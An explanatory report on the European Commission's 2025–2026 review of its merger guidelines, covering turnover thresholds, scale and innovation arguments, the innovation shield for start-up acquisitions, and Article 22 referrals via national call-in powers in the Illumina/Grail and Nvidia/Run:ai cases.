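# The EU merger guidelines review: innovation, call-in powers and AI acqui-hires

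## How EU merger control works and how the guidelines were revised

Under EU merger control, the European Commission, the EU's executive, examines large mergers and acquisitions before they go ahead and can prohibit those that would damage competition. The system is based on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), which lawyers usually call the Merger Regulation. The Commission also publishes merger guidelines that explain how it assesses deals. On 7 December 2026 it adopted new guidelines after a nineteen-month review.

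The Merger Regulation alone determines whether the Commission has jurisdiction to review a deal. Whether the deal would harm competition is a separate question, for which the Regulation sets out a short legal test and the guidelines provide the detail. The distinction is important for purchases of start-ups, because a deal can harm competition and still fall outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

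### Which deals the Commission can review

The Regulation covers only "concentrations", meaning transactions that bring about a lasting change in the control of a business and therefore in the structure of the market. Full mergers and takeovers both count. A joint venture counts if it performs all the functions of an independent company on a lasting basis, so a laboratory that two firms set up solely for their own research would normally fall outside. The Commission treats several transactions as one concentration if they depend on one another, or if they are a series of share purchases made within a reasonably short time.

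A deal is a concentration only if it brings a change of control. Article 3 of the Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a business, through shares, contracts or any other means. legalblog.ie's *EU Merger Control* explains that a holding below 50% can give control in practice where the other shares are widely spread. An investor with 40% will win most shareholder votes if thousands of small holders own the rest and few of them vote. Two investors can also control a company jointly, for instance when each can veto its budget or business plan, so that they have to agree. Buying a minority stake of 10% with no such rights is not a concentration, whatever the price. It is much less clear whether an acqui-hire (hiring away a company's key staff, often with a licence to its technology) amounts to a change of control.

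A concentration must also be large enough, measured by turnover (annual sales). Under the Regulation, it must meet every condition of at least one of two turnover tests. The main test, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711* reproduces, requires the firms to have combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them to each have EU turnover of more than €250 million. The second test, as legalblog.ie's *Mergers & Concentrations [EU]* sets it out, has lower thresholds but adds conditions on sales in individual countries. Under both tests, a deal stays with the national authorities if each firm earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

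Suppose, for example, that a software company with sales of €60 billion worldwide, including €15 billion in the EU, buys a start-up for €8 billion. The start-up has a promising product but almost no customers, and it sells €6 million a year worldwide, including €4 million in the EU.

| Test | Condition | The example | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion | Just over €60 billion | Yes |
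| Main | EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two firms | €15 billion and €4 million | No |
| Alternative | Combined worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion | Just over €60 billion | Yes |
| Alternative | Combined turnover above €100 million in each of at least three member states | The buyer exceeds this alone | Yes |
| Alternative | Turnover above €25 million for each of at least two firms, in each of at least three of those states | The start-up has at most €4 million in any state | No |
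| Alternative | EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two firms | €15 billion and €4 million | No |

The deal fails both tests because the target's EU sales are too low. A buyer ten times larger would not change the result, and neither would a price ten times higher, because neither test considers the price. The companies would have to notify the Commission only if the start-up's EU sales grew more than twenty-five-fold, with over €25 million in each of three countries. Turnover is useful as a test because companies can look it up and know whether they must notify a deal. But it measures past sales, and a buyer that pays €8 billion for a firm with €6 million in revenue is betting on future sales.

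The Commission designates certain companies as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on large online platforms. Gatekeepers are among the most likely buyers of technology start-ups, but the turnover tests treat them like any other firm.

Concentrations below the thresholds are in principle for the member states to review. National merger rules differ, and not every state has had a merger review system (Luxembourg is the exception that has come before the EU courts), so a company may have to notify the same deal in several countries or in none. A member state can sometimes refer such a deal to the Commission under Article 22 of the Regulation, a power that is at the centre of a long legal dispute. Companies must notify the Commission of deals above the thresholds and may not complete them until it has decided. National authorities then generally cannot apply their own competition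 law to these deals, under what the Regulation calls a "one-stop shop". The rules also cover foreign companies with substantial operations in the EU, so two American firms may need the Commission's approval.

### How the Commission judges harm

The Commission assesses whether a deal would significantly impede effective competition in the EU or a substantial part of it. This test dates from 2004. Under the previous regulation, from 1989, the Commission could prohibit a concentration that created or strengthened a dominant position and thereby impeded competition. It was unclear whether that covered all harmful mergers in markets with few suppliers. For example, if four firms have market shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and two of the smaller ones merge, the new firm matches the leader's share and may not be dominant. But customers can no longer play the two merging firms off against each other,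 and the remaining suppliers feel less pressure to keep prices down. The Council rewrote the test so that the Commission could clearly act in such cases. Dominance remains the typical form of harm, but the Commission no longer has to find it. The Regulation also treats a combined market share of up to 25% as an indication that a deal is harmless.

The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, published in April 2026, divide the burden of proof between the Commission and the merging firms. The Commission must establish that the merger, taken as a whole, would significantly impede competition. It does this with a "theory of harm", which explains how the deal would allow firms to raise prices, cut quality or innovate less. It does not have to quantify the loss to consumers in every case. The merging firms must prove any benefits,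 which competition lawyers call efficiencies, and explain in a "theory of benefit" how these would reach consumers and offset the harm.

Under the draft, both sides face the same standard of evidence. The Commission may use any kind of evidence, including the firms' internal documents and their customers' views, and it need not rank statistical work above other material. Law firms disagreed about how much of this was new. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* (2026) calls the single "more likely than not" standard the draft's central liberalising change, and expects arguments about benefits to play a meaningful role for the first time. By contrast, Mondaq's *Draft EU Merger Guidelines* says the draft largely consolidates trends already visible in the Commission's decisions. The Regulation supports this more cautious reading, at least on the law, because it has allowed for "substantiated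 and likely efficiencies" since 2004. The draft could still change how often such arguments succeed.

One early case suggests that an equal standard will not make benefits easy to prove. Airbus and Air France planned a joint venture to maintain components for the A350 aircraft, and they raised efficiencies early. The European Commission's competition newsroom called this the first example of the "renewed role of efficiencies". The Commission found the claimed savings plausible at first sight but could not verify them during its first-phase investigation. It still cleared the deal without conditions, so the clearance did not depend on the savings.

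If the Commission finds no significant impediment, it approves the deal unconditionally. If it does find one, the companies can offer remedies, such as selling part of the business, and if these are inadequate it prohibits the deal. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026), more than 99% of its merger decisions over the previous ten years were clearances, and about 95% of those were unconditional. These figures exclude deals that companies abandoned during a review or never proposed because they expected objections, as well as acquisitions below the thresholds.

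### What guidelines can and cannot do

The Merger Regulation calls on the Commission to publish guidance on how it assesses concentrations. Companies can hold the Commission to this guidance. In the April draft, the Commission accepts that the guidelines bind it and that it cannot depart from them without justification, citing a 2023 Court of Justice judgment on a British mobile phone merger.

The Commission must still enforce the Regulation, and the draft allows it to depart from the guidelines where necessary, for example when technology produces an unforeseen business model. The EU courts interpret the Regulation independently, and if a court reads the legal test differently, its reading prevails.

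Guidelines also cannot change the Regulation, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted about the draft. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said the day before publication, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it," according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). A new reading of the phrase "significantly impede effective competition" can matter a lot to a deal under review, but a threshold of €250 million leaves no comparable room for interpretation. The Council adopted the Regulation, principally under a treaty article that required the member states to agree unanimously, and it also has the power to revise the thresholds.

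The buyer of the €8 billion start-up in the example could therefore complete the deal without notifying the Commission, however strict the guidance on purchases of young innovators. That guidance would apply only if the deal reached the Commission by some other route.

### The review of 2025 and 2026

The review covered the 2004 Horizontal Merger Guidelines, which dealt with mergers between actual or potential competitors, and the 2008 Non-Horizontal Merger Guidelines. The latter dealt with mergers between firms at different levels of a supply chain or in neighbouring markets, such as a chip maker and a computer manufacturer. The European Commission (2026) explained that digitalisation, globalisation and decarbonisation had since changed many markets, and that it wanted the guidelines to reflect its later decisions and the case law of the Court of Justice.

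The Commission opened the review on 8 May 2025, eight months after Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness. A general consultation ran until 3 September 2025. In parallel the Commission put technical questions to specialists in seven topic papers:

- A: competitiveness and resilience
- B: assessing market power
- C: innovation and other dynamic elements
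- D: sustainability and clean technologies
- E: digitalisation
- F: efficiencies
- G: public policy, security and labour markets

*Scale on up*, by the law firm Weil, found broad support among respondents for an assessment that takes better account of innovation, investment and other long-term effects. The Commission discussed the responses at workshops on 4 December 2025 and 20 January 2026, and held a conference on 5 March. It published the draft on 30 April, held a third workshop on 10 June and took comments until 26 June.

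Some of the economic evidence came late for people responding to the consultation. The Commission had hired the consultancy Oxera and a group of academics to study the dynamic effects of mergers, meaning their longer-term effects on investment, innovation and market entry. It scheduled the workshop on that study for 11 September, eleven weeks after the consultation closed. A second study, by the economists Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs, appeared on 4 September. They linked merging firms and their rivals to patent records and company accounts, and compared them with similar firms to estimate how mergers affected innovation and markups, the gap between price and cost. The Commission could use both studies in finishing the text, but respondents could not have used the second.

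According to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*, the EU's top competition official said that enforcers planned to clarify the draft, including on how gains in environmental resilience could help a deal win approval. Germany and France had pushed for changes to the merger rules, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026), while regulators insisted that shoppers would still be protected from higher prices.

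On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted a single text to replace its 2004 and 2008 guidelines. It covers the benefits of scale, effects on innovation and the circumstances in which member states may intervene in a deal on other grounds (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). The new text applies to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats*, 2026). It therefore covers a deal signed in November 2026 and notified in January, but a deal notified in December comes under the old guidelines even if the Commission decides it in the spring. In practice the cutoff may be less strict, because A&O Shearman reported that the Commission planned to apply the core elements of the draft before adopting the final version.

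## Scale and innovation in the new guidelines

Under the new guidelines, the Commission looks more favourably on mergers that help companies grow and innovate, and more closely at large firms that buy small innovators. Mario Draghi's report of September 2024 strongly influenced the more favourable view. The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) also mentions a 2024 report by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. Both men warned that Europe risked falling behind the United States and China.

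### The argument of the Draghi report

Draghi argued that many European firms are too small to innovate at the frontier, that mergers can give them the scale they lack, and that the Commission has given too little weight to future innovation when it reviews those mergers.

The point about size depends on fixed costs. A laboratory that costs €1 billion a year takes 10% of the revenue of a company with €10 billion in sales, but only 5% for a company with €20 billion. The larger company can afford projects that the smaller one cannot. In telecoms, the fixed cost is mostly the network, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) noted that Draghi's report gave prominence to the benefits of scale in that sector. Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness* (2026) reports that Letta also called for consolidation in strategic sectors such as telecoms.

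But firms can be small for reasons that a merger does not fix, such as a shortage of growth capital or national rules that make it costly to sell across borders. Merger control is also unlikely to be the main reason firms stay small, since the Commission cleared the merger in over 99% of its decisions in the past decade. Companies may have dropped some mergers because they expected the Commission to block them, but nobody knows how many.

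Supporters of larger European firms often cite one of the Commission's rare prohibitions, its February 2019 decision to block a merger between the rail businesses of Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom. The companies and both governments argued that Europe needed a manufacturer large enough to compete with CRRC, the Chinese state-owned train maker. The Commission found that CRRC was unlikely to enter the European market for very high-speed trains in the foreseeable future, and that railway operators would meanwhile face higher prices for trains and signalling. Within weeks, France and Germany called for changes to the merger rules. Unable to merge with its closest European rival, Alstom later grew by buying Bombardier's rail business, a purchase the Commission approved with conditions.

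Mergers can remove a reason to innovate, which complicates Draghi's second premise, that they can supply useful scale. Two firms racing to develop the same product each fear losing customers to the other, and this pressure weakens when one company owns both. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, written for the consumer organisation BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argued that mergers had on average reduced innovation and raised markups.

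The study by Stiebale and Szücs, which the European Commission published in September, examined the same two outcomes by comparing merging firms with similar ones. If merging firms went from 100 patents a year to 95 while similar firms went from 100 to 105, the estimated effect of merging would be ten fewer patents a year. The method's weak point is the matching, because companies that are running out of ideas may be the most inclined to merge. Even so, a negative average would weaken the case that the Commission has been too strict, since almost all the deals it reviews go ahead.

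In *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026) showed that, in a standard model of competition between a few firms with several products each, a merger benefits consumers if and only if it raises the merging firms' combined revenue. Roughly speaking, customers leave if the merged firm raises its prices, and arrive if it cuts them or improves its products. To apply the test, they estimated what the firms would have earned without the merger. The test would probably miss much of the harm from abandoning a project that was still ten years from market. Mergers can help or harm consumers under this test, which is a reason to keep judging deals one by one.

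The premise that the Commission neglects future innovation is much more convincing for benefits than for harms. The Commission was already intervening over future innovation in 2017, when it made the chemical company DuPont sell most of its pesticide research organisation before merging with its competitor Dow. But it has rarely accepted claims of efficiencies, as Weil observed. In *Lessons from the life and death of merger efficiency claims*, the consultancy Compass Lexecon objected to the Commission's practice of giving benefits less weight the later they arrive. Merging firms pay the costs of integration in the first few years, whereas new investment may take much longer to pay off. Although benefits are less certain when they are further away, the same is true of harms.

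Draghi proposed an "innovation defence", under which companies could show that a merger would increase their ability and incentive to innovate. Companies know far more about their research plans than the Commission does, and could promise research investment that they never make. As a safeguard, he proposed that firms using the defence commit to levels of investment that the authorities could monitor afterwards.

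### The Commission's study of dynamic effects

The European Commission (2026) wanted a study of dynamic effects that would review the research, analyse when mergers help or harm future competition, apply that analysis to real cases, and assess how likely these effects are in practice. For the study, Oxera and economists from Aalto, Toulouse and Padua drew on more than 450 publications and dozens of past merger cases.

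The study found that a merger's effects on investment and innovation can either add to its immediate effects on prices or offset them. It proposed weighing both by "expected consumer welfare", which weights uncertain effects by their probability. For example, a merger might cost consumers €200 million in higher prices but have a 30% chance of producing a new treatment worth €1 billion to them. The expected benefit would be €300 million, so consumers would gain €100 million on average. Oxera and its co-authors added a sliding scale, under which larger or more immediate harm requires stronger benefits.

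In practice, the hard part is estimating the 30%. A company might estimate 60% and a competitor 5%, and the result would change sign between the two. The framework makes such disagreements visible but does not show whether mergers usually help European firms innovate.

### When scale counts in favour of a merger

EUbusiness reports that the Commission promised practical guidance on distinguishing pro-competitive growth from harmful market power when it announced the final text. The announcement gives no market-share thresholds. The detailed conditions and figures are in the April draft.

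In the draft, the European Commission said that it "regards positively" mergers that increase scale while maintaining effective competition. It was most welcoming to companies that combine complementary activities in different member states without significant overlaps. A Spanish and a Polish software company with different customers would be an example. It also listed mergers that:

- make possible research projects too large for either firm alone
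- help firms compete in global markets against a few established companies
- secure critical inputs or support investment in defence

Under the draft guidelines, if a merger increases scale but also harms competition, the Commission weighs its benefits under the ordinary rules on efficiencies, and the companies have to prove them. Siemens and Alstom could point to a global rival, but they overlapped in the markets where the Commission feared higher prices. The draft would have given them more arguments, but it probably would not have saved the deal.

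The Commission looks more favourably on mergers between companies that do not compete with each other, since these remove no direct rivalry and may allow useful integration. It makes an exception for firms with significant market power, which might use such a merger to shut out rivals or entrench their position.

### Proving a theory of benefit

The guidelines' closest equivalent to Draghi's innovation defence is the theory of benefit, in which the merging companies explain, with evidence, how consumers would gain. According to the consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2026), earlier guidance concentrated on costs, prices and quality, while the draft gave much more room to "dynamic" efficiencies such as increased innovation and investment. The Commission would weigh the size and timing of these efficiencies against the harm from the merger.

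Suppose two mobile operators say merging would let them build a faster network. They would need verifiable evidence of the investment, such as budgets and engineering plans. They would also have to show that the benefit depends on the merger, which is difficult if they could share masts under a contract instead. Finally, customers would have to benefit, since higher profits alone do not count.

Freshfields cited the merger of Vodafone and Three in the UK to show that investment commitments can be verifiable and sufficient to offset harm. The UK competition authority cleared the merger in December 2024 after the companies gave binding commitments to upgrade their network. This approach is close to Draghi's safeguard, but it is easier to apply to networks than to research, because an authority can count new masts, while a research team may spend its whole budget without discovering anything.

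The Oxera study is also in some tension with the "more likely than not" standard that A&O Shearman saw in the draft. On a strict reading, the new treatment with a 30% chance of success would be given no weight because it will probably fail, even though it is worth €300 million in the expected-welfare calculation. The companies could try to meet the standard by arguing that the merger will more likely than not increase the *chance* of a new treatment. The same reasoning would help the Commission when it alleges harm to a research project that might have failed anyway.

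### Killer acquisitions

The final guidelines cover killer acquisitions for the first time. In these deals, the buyer stops or delays the target's competing project.

Suppose a company makes a profit of €500 million a year from its product, and a start-up is developing a rival product. If the start-up launches, it will earn €150 million a year and the incumbent's profit will fall to €300 million. Development costs the equivalent of €40 million a year, so an independent start-up would go ahead.

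Now suppose the incumbent buys it. Owning both products, the incumbent can keep both prices high and earn €520 million, or €480 million after development costs. It would earn €500 million without the project, so it drops the project. If the project were nearly finished and the remaining costs were only €5 million a year, the incumbent would make more by launching, with a profit of €515 million. Customers would then get the new product but not the price competition.

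In the draft guidelines, the European Commission says a merger can be harmful even if the new product reaches the market, because the owner has less reason to make its two products compete. It also notes that early projects can be especially vulnerable to cancellation, since a buyer that cancels them avoids more of the cost. In a "reverse killer acquisition", the buyer drops its own project and keeps the target's.

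To judge the risk, the Commission looks at the buyer's market power and at how many comparable projects other firms are running. It may also examine the buyer's plans for the project and whether the buyer closed research programmes after earlier acquisitions. None of this proves intent, and a company may cancel a project because the science failed. The draft guidance therefore covers the incentives the merger creates as well as the buyer's stated plans.

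Some firms compete in research before either is planning a specific product. The Commission can object to a merger between two of them if few others have similar laboratories, staff or patents. It had this kind of concern about the merger of Dow and DuPont.

### The innovation shield

Most purchases of start-ups are not killer acquisitions, and investors often fund a start-up in the hope of selling it. The innovation shield is meant to reassure these investors. If a deal involving a small innovative company or a research project meets certain conditions, the Commission will in principle not object to it on any theory of harm.

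The draft's conditions depend on how the two businesses are related. If they have no connection, the shield applies. If both have research projects aimed at the same market, at least three other firms must have independent projects of similar competitive potential. If they have overlapping research capabilities, their combined share may not exceed 25%, either in that field of innovation or in research across the industry.

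The most important case for start-ups is a research project that overlaps with the buyer's existing product. The buyer may have a market share of at most 40%, and at least three other firms must have comparable independent projects. A buyer that fails this test can still use the shield to acquire a start-up, provided that it is neither the largest firm in the market nor a gatekeeper. The results can be surprising, as these examples show for a start-up with no other link to the buyer:

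| Buyer | Market share | Comparable independent projects | Does the shield apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gatekeeper | 30% | Three | Yes, under the main test |
| Gatekeeper | 30% | Two | No |
| Gatekeeper, far behind a leader with 60% | 5% | Two | No |
| Other firm, behind the market leader | 30% | Two | Yes, under the start-up exception |
| Other firm, behind a leader with 50% | 45% | None | Yes, under the start-up exception |
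| Other firm, the market leader | 35% | Two | No |

The third and fifth rows are hard to reconcile with a concern about market power. A gatekeeper with 5% of a market loses the shield because of its position in other markets, even though it might use the start-up to challenge the leader. A firm with 45% keeps the shield even if it is buying the only project that could threaten its product. The exception has no upper limit on market share, and in a market with two large firms, a close second can have almost as much reason as the leader to shut down a project.

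The Commission can still approve a deal that loses the shield. The gatekeeper with 5% would go through the ordinary assessment and might well get approval. The shield also does not bring a deal before the Commission in the first place.

A similar exception applies when the start-up's project is in a market closely related to the buyer's, such as the market for a component. The main limit is again 40%, but there is no requirement for three other projects.

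### Entrenchment

A dominant firm can also harm competition by continuing a start-up's product and using it well. In entrenchment, the firm acquires assets that make it harder for rivals to enter its market or expand.

The Commission relied on this kind of reasoning in September 2023, when it prohibited Booking, the hotel reservation company, from buying the flight booking company eTraveli. The two mainly sold different things, but the Commission worried that travellers who booked a flight would then book a hotel with the same company, making it harder for rival hotel sites to win customers. Booking could answer that travellers like to arrange a whole trip in one place.

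The entrenchment theory is controversial because the same asset can make a product better and a market harder to enter, and customers may enjoy the improvement for years before they notice that they have fewer alternatives. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, objected that entrenchment and several other theories in the draft depend on contestable predictions about distant market conditions. But the Commission also has to make predictions when it accepts a theory of benefit, and it is hard to see why forecasts ten years ahead should be good enough to justify a merger if they are too speculative to block one.

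### Reactions to the draft and the final text

BEUC's criticism that merger control was already too lenient applies with some force to the start-up exception. The exception also matters because small innovators are often the main source of future competition. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* described the shield as exempting start-up acquisitions from intervention, subject to a few conditions. The law firm Noerr more cautiously called it a "quasi-safe harbour", which seems closer to the text, since the Commission promised only "in principle" not to object.

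Large buyers had the opposite complaint. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) identified tighter rules for acquisitions by dominant companies as one of the draft's five main aims. Noerr doubted whether dominant firms would gain from the new openness to scale. A&O Shearman warned that the Commission would have more ways to challenge a deal and greater discretion in important areas. It makes sense to treat dominant buyers differently because they have the most to lose from a new competitor, but the case for excluding a gatekeeper from the start-up exception is much weaker in a market where it barely sells anything.

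The most practical complaint was about uncertainty. Charles River Associates' *Response to Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) welcomed the more explicit guidance on innovation, but ICLE found the draft "broad in ambition but thin in operational guidance" and asked for clearer rules. Even the shield, with its numerical limits, depends on judgements that companies cannot easily make in advance, such as whether three other research projects have "similar" competitive potential. A buyer may know very little about its rivals' secret projects, and the meaning of a "small" company varies by industry. Clearer limits would make the shield easier to use, but would also help companies design deals around them.

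The final text does not seem to have ended the argument. The Commission kept the shield and the guidance on killer acquisitions, and said it would continue to block deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense. It also promised more predictability. But its announcement mentions neither the exclusion of gatekeepers nor the 40% limit, so it does not show whether the Commission made concessions to either side on the details. In *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe's competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* (2026), the telecoms association Connect Europe responded to the final version by asking for confidence and predictability in how the Commission applies it. Telecoms companies had been among the strongest supporters of a more favourable approach to scale, and were still waiting to see whether it would lead the Commission to approve a merger.

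## Call-in powers for deals below the thresholds

Since 2021 the Commission has tried two ways of using referrals from member states to review deals below its turnover thresholds without changing the Merger Regulation. The Court of Justice rejected one in 2024. The chip maker Nvidia has challenged the other before the General Court, the EU's lower court.

### Article 22 and the 2021 policy

Article 22 of the Regulation allows a member state to ask the Commission to review a concentration below the EU thresholds. The deal must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition in the requesting state. The state must make the request within 15 working days of the deal's notification or, if no notification is required, of the day it learns of the deal. Other states can then join the request.

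Lawyers call the article the "Dutch clause", because the Netherlands had no merger control of its own when the Council adopted the first merger regulation in 1989. Nearly all member states have since set up their own systems. For years the Commission discouraged states from referring deals that their own authorities had no power to review. It reversed this policy on 26 March 2021 by publishing new guidance on Article 22, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. From then on, France could have referred the deal for the €8 billion start-up in the earlier example even if it fell below every French threshold. Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* (2025) points out that authorities could in effect bypass all national and EU thresholds.

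### Illumina and Grail

The Commission first used the policy on Illumina, an American maker of DNA sequencing machines. Illumina had founded Grail, which develops blood tests for detecting cancer early, and spun it off in 2016. In September 2020, the companies announced that Illumina would buy Grail back. Reuters reported a price of $7.1 billion. Grail had no turnover anywhere, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state.

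After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited the member states to refer the deal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), France did so, and Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined the request. (Iceland and Norway are outside the EU but take part through the European Economic Area, or EEA.) The Commission accepted in April 2021. Its concern was access to Illumina's machines rather than a killer acquisition. Grail's competitors needed the machines to develop and run their own tests, and Illumina might charge them more or serve them badly once it owned Grail.

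Illumina maintained that the Commission had no jurisdiction and completed the purchase in August 2021, while the review was still under way. The General Court sided with the Commission in July 2022, and two months later the Commission prohibited the deal. In 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million for completing early. Legal Dive noted that this was about 10% of the company's annual revenue and the largest fine available. The Commission also ordered Illumina to undo the purchase. Illumina spun Grail off again in June 2024, keeping 14.5% of the shares (Illumina, 2024).

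On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions accepting the referral. The Commission had argued that the wording of Article 22 was clear. As ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024) shows, the Court found that the wording did not settle which deals below the thresholds a state could refer, so it looked at the article's history and purpose. It found that the Council had written the article for states with no merger control, and had later extended it so that companies facing reviews in several countries could deal with the Commission alone. It did not find that the Council had intended a general "corrective mechanism" for harmful deals that the thresholds missed.

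The Court also relied on legal certainty. Companies must be able to work out easily whether an authority has to examine their deal, which authority that is and what procedure applies. Under the Commission's policy, they would have had to guess whether any of about thirty authorities might refer a deal that none of them could review. The Court said that if the thresholds excluded too many deals from review, the EU legislature could change them, and member states could lower their own.

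Without a valid referral, the Commission had no power to prohibit Illumina's purchase of Grail or to fine anyone over it, as the law firm McDermott's *Illumina/GRAIL* explains. The Court did not decide whether the purchase was harmful. Three days after the judgment, the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order to undo the deal and the fine. It later withdrew the 2021 guidance.

### The route that remains

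Under the judgment, a state with its own merger rules can refer a deal only if its authority could review the deal under national law. Some states had already given their authorities a call-in power, which lets them demand notification of a particular deal below the national thresholds. On the day of the judgment, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said these laws already made referrals possible in more cases than at the time of Illumina's deal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court backs US firms in competition case*.

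Nine member states had a call-in power in June 2026, according to the European Competition Network (2026), which brings together the Commission and the national authorities. They were Bulgaria, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Iceland and Norway also had one. Twelve more member states were considering introducing one: Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and Slovakia. Law firms' lists differ slightly, and Weil's *Catch me if you can part II* includes Cyprus instead of Bulgaria among the nine.

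The laws set very different conditions:

| State | Size of the companies | Risk to competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | One of the two national turnover thresholds, or combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion | Concrete risks to competition |
| Denmark | Combined Danish turnover of at least DKK 50 million (about €7 million) | A risk of a significant impediment to effective competition |
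| Sweden | Combined Swedish turnover above SEK 1 billion (about €90 million) | "Special reasons" for a review |
| Ireland | No condition | A possible effect on competition in Ireland |

The size conditions do little to keep large buyers' deals from being called in. The software company in the earlier example, with worldwide sales of €60 billion, meets the Italian condition on its own, however little the start-up sells. It would probably meet the Danish and Swedish conditions too, since both count the two firms' sales together. The EU tests, by contrast, require substantial sales from at least two firms. Italy also requires a link to its own market, but research potentially relevant to Italy can be enough, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition*. The Italian authority can act up to six months after a deal closes,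 and the companies then have 30 days to file a notification.

Authorities have used these powers sparingly. Lithuania called in only five deals in two decades, according to Financier Worldwide's *Merger control and the rise of national call-in powers in the EU*. Denmark first used its power in August 2025, when it called in Uber's completed purchase of the company that owns the taxi firm Dantaxi. It called in a merger of medical equipment suppliers the next day. Ireland followed in March 2026, calling in the healthcare group Uniphar's planned purchase of the software company TouchStore.

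Italy is the exception. A&O Shearman's *Driving uncertainty* counts ten Italian call-ins since 2023. Two ended in remedies, and in a third the companies abandoned the deal. By comparison, roughly one in seventeen Commission merger decisions ends in remedies or a prohibition. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is consistent with the Italian authority choosing its cases well.

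Luxembourg can refer deals without a call-in power because it has no merger control, which is the situation the Council originally wrote Article 22 for. It referred the purchase of the drinks company Boissons Heintz by its competitor Brasserie Nationale, the country's largest brewery, and the Commission cleared the deal after the companies agreed to sell part of the business. In July 2025 the General Court confirmed that the Commission could accept such referrals, and the companies appealed. In theory Luxembourg could also refer an American technology deal with effects across the EU, but Weil found no sign that the country's authority wants to do so without a clear local connection. Luxembourg is also preparing a merger law that would end its special position.

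### Nvidia and Run:ai

Italy's call-in power led to the test case. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes software that distributes AI computing work across a customer's chips so that fewer sit idle. Nvidia, the leading supplier of those chips, agreed to buy it for $700 million. Run:ai had negligible revenue, and the deal fell below both the EU thresholds and Italy's ordinary ones. In September 2024, the month of the Illumina judgment, the Italian authority called in the deal and referred it to the Commission.

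The Commission accepted the referral at the end of October, and Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral*. In December the Commission approved it without conditions. It thought Nvidia was probably dominant in chips for data centres, but that customers would still have good alternatives to Run:ai's software. ARTICLE 19's *European Commission* criticised the approval. The campaign group and others had asked for an in-depth investigation because they feared Nvidia would use the software to strengthen its position in chips.

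Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025, even though the Commission had approved its acquisition of Run:ai. Nvidia may well buy more start-ups, and it wants to know whether the Commission can review those deals too. According to the case notice on EUR-Lex, Nvidia argues that the Commission breached the Illumina judgment by accepting a referral based on "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". Digital Policy Alert's *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation of the Run:ai Labs acquisition* reports that Nvidia also contends Italy made its request too late. If the judges agreed about the deadline, they could annul the referral without deciding whether call-in powers are a valid basis for one.

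The Illumina judgment helps both sides. Nvidia can rely on what the Court of Justice said about certainty, since no company can easily predict whether the Italian authority will see a concrete risk in its deal. The Commission can rely on the Court's rule, because Italian law gave the authority power to review the Run:ai deal, whereas France had no power to review Illumina's purchase of Grail. The Court also accepted that states could widen their own jurisdiction, although it referred to lower turnover thresholds, which are much more predictable than a discretionary power.

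At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia's lawyers called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). This may be a bad sign for Nvidia, because if Italy's use of its own law stands unchallenged, the EU judges could treat the Italian authority as competent and find the Illumina rule satisfied.

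The judgment still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. The Commission has been cautious in the meantime. Weil wrote in mid-2026 that the Commission had accepted no referrals based on call-in powers since Run:ai.

### Other ways to reach small deals

Lowering the turnover threshold for targets would not have caught the Grail deal, because Grail had no sales. Low thresholds also bring in many harmless deals. Ireland's were so low that its authority reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, and new thresholds from July 2026 were expected to roughly halve that number.

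Germany and Austria instead require notification of some deals because of their price. The €8 billion start-up would easily exceed either country's threshold, but the target must also have substantial operations in the country, and it is unclear whether a few million euros of sales are enough. A&O Shearman reports that a German supreme court ruling did not settle how the German test applies. It also reports that Germany, which has long criticised call-in powers, is reconsidering them.

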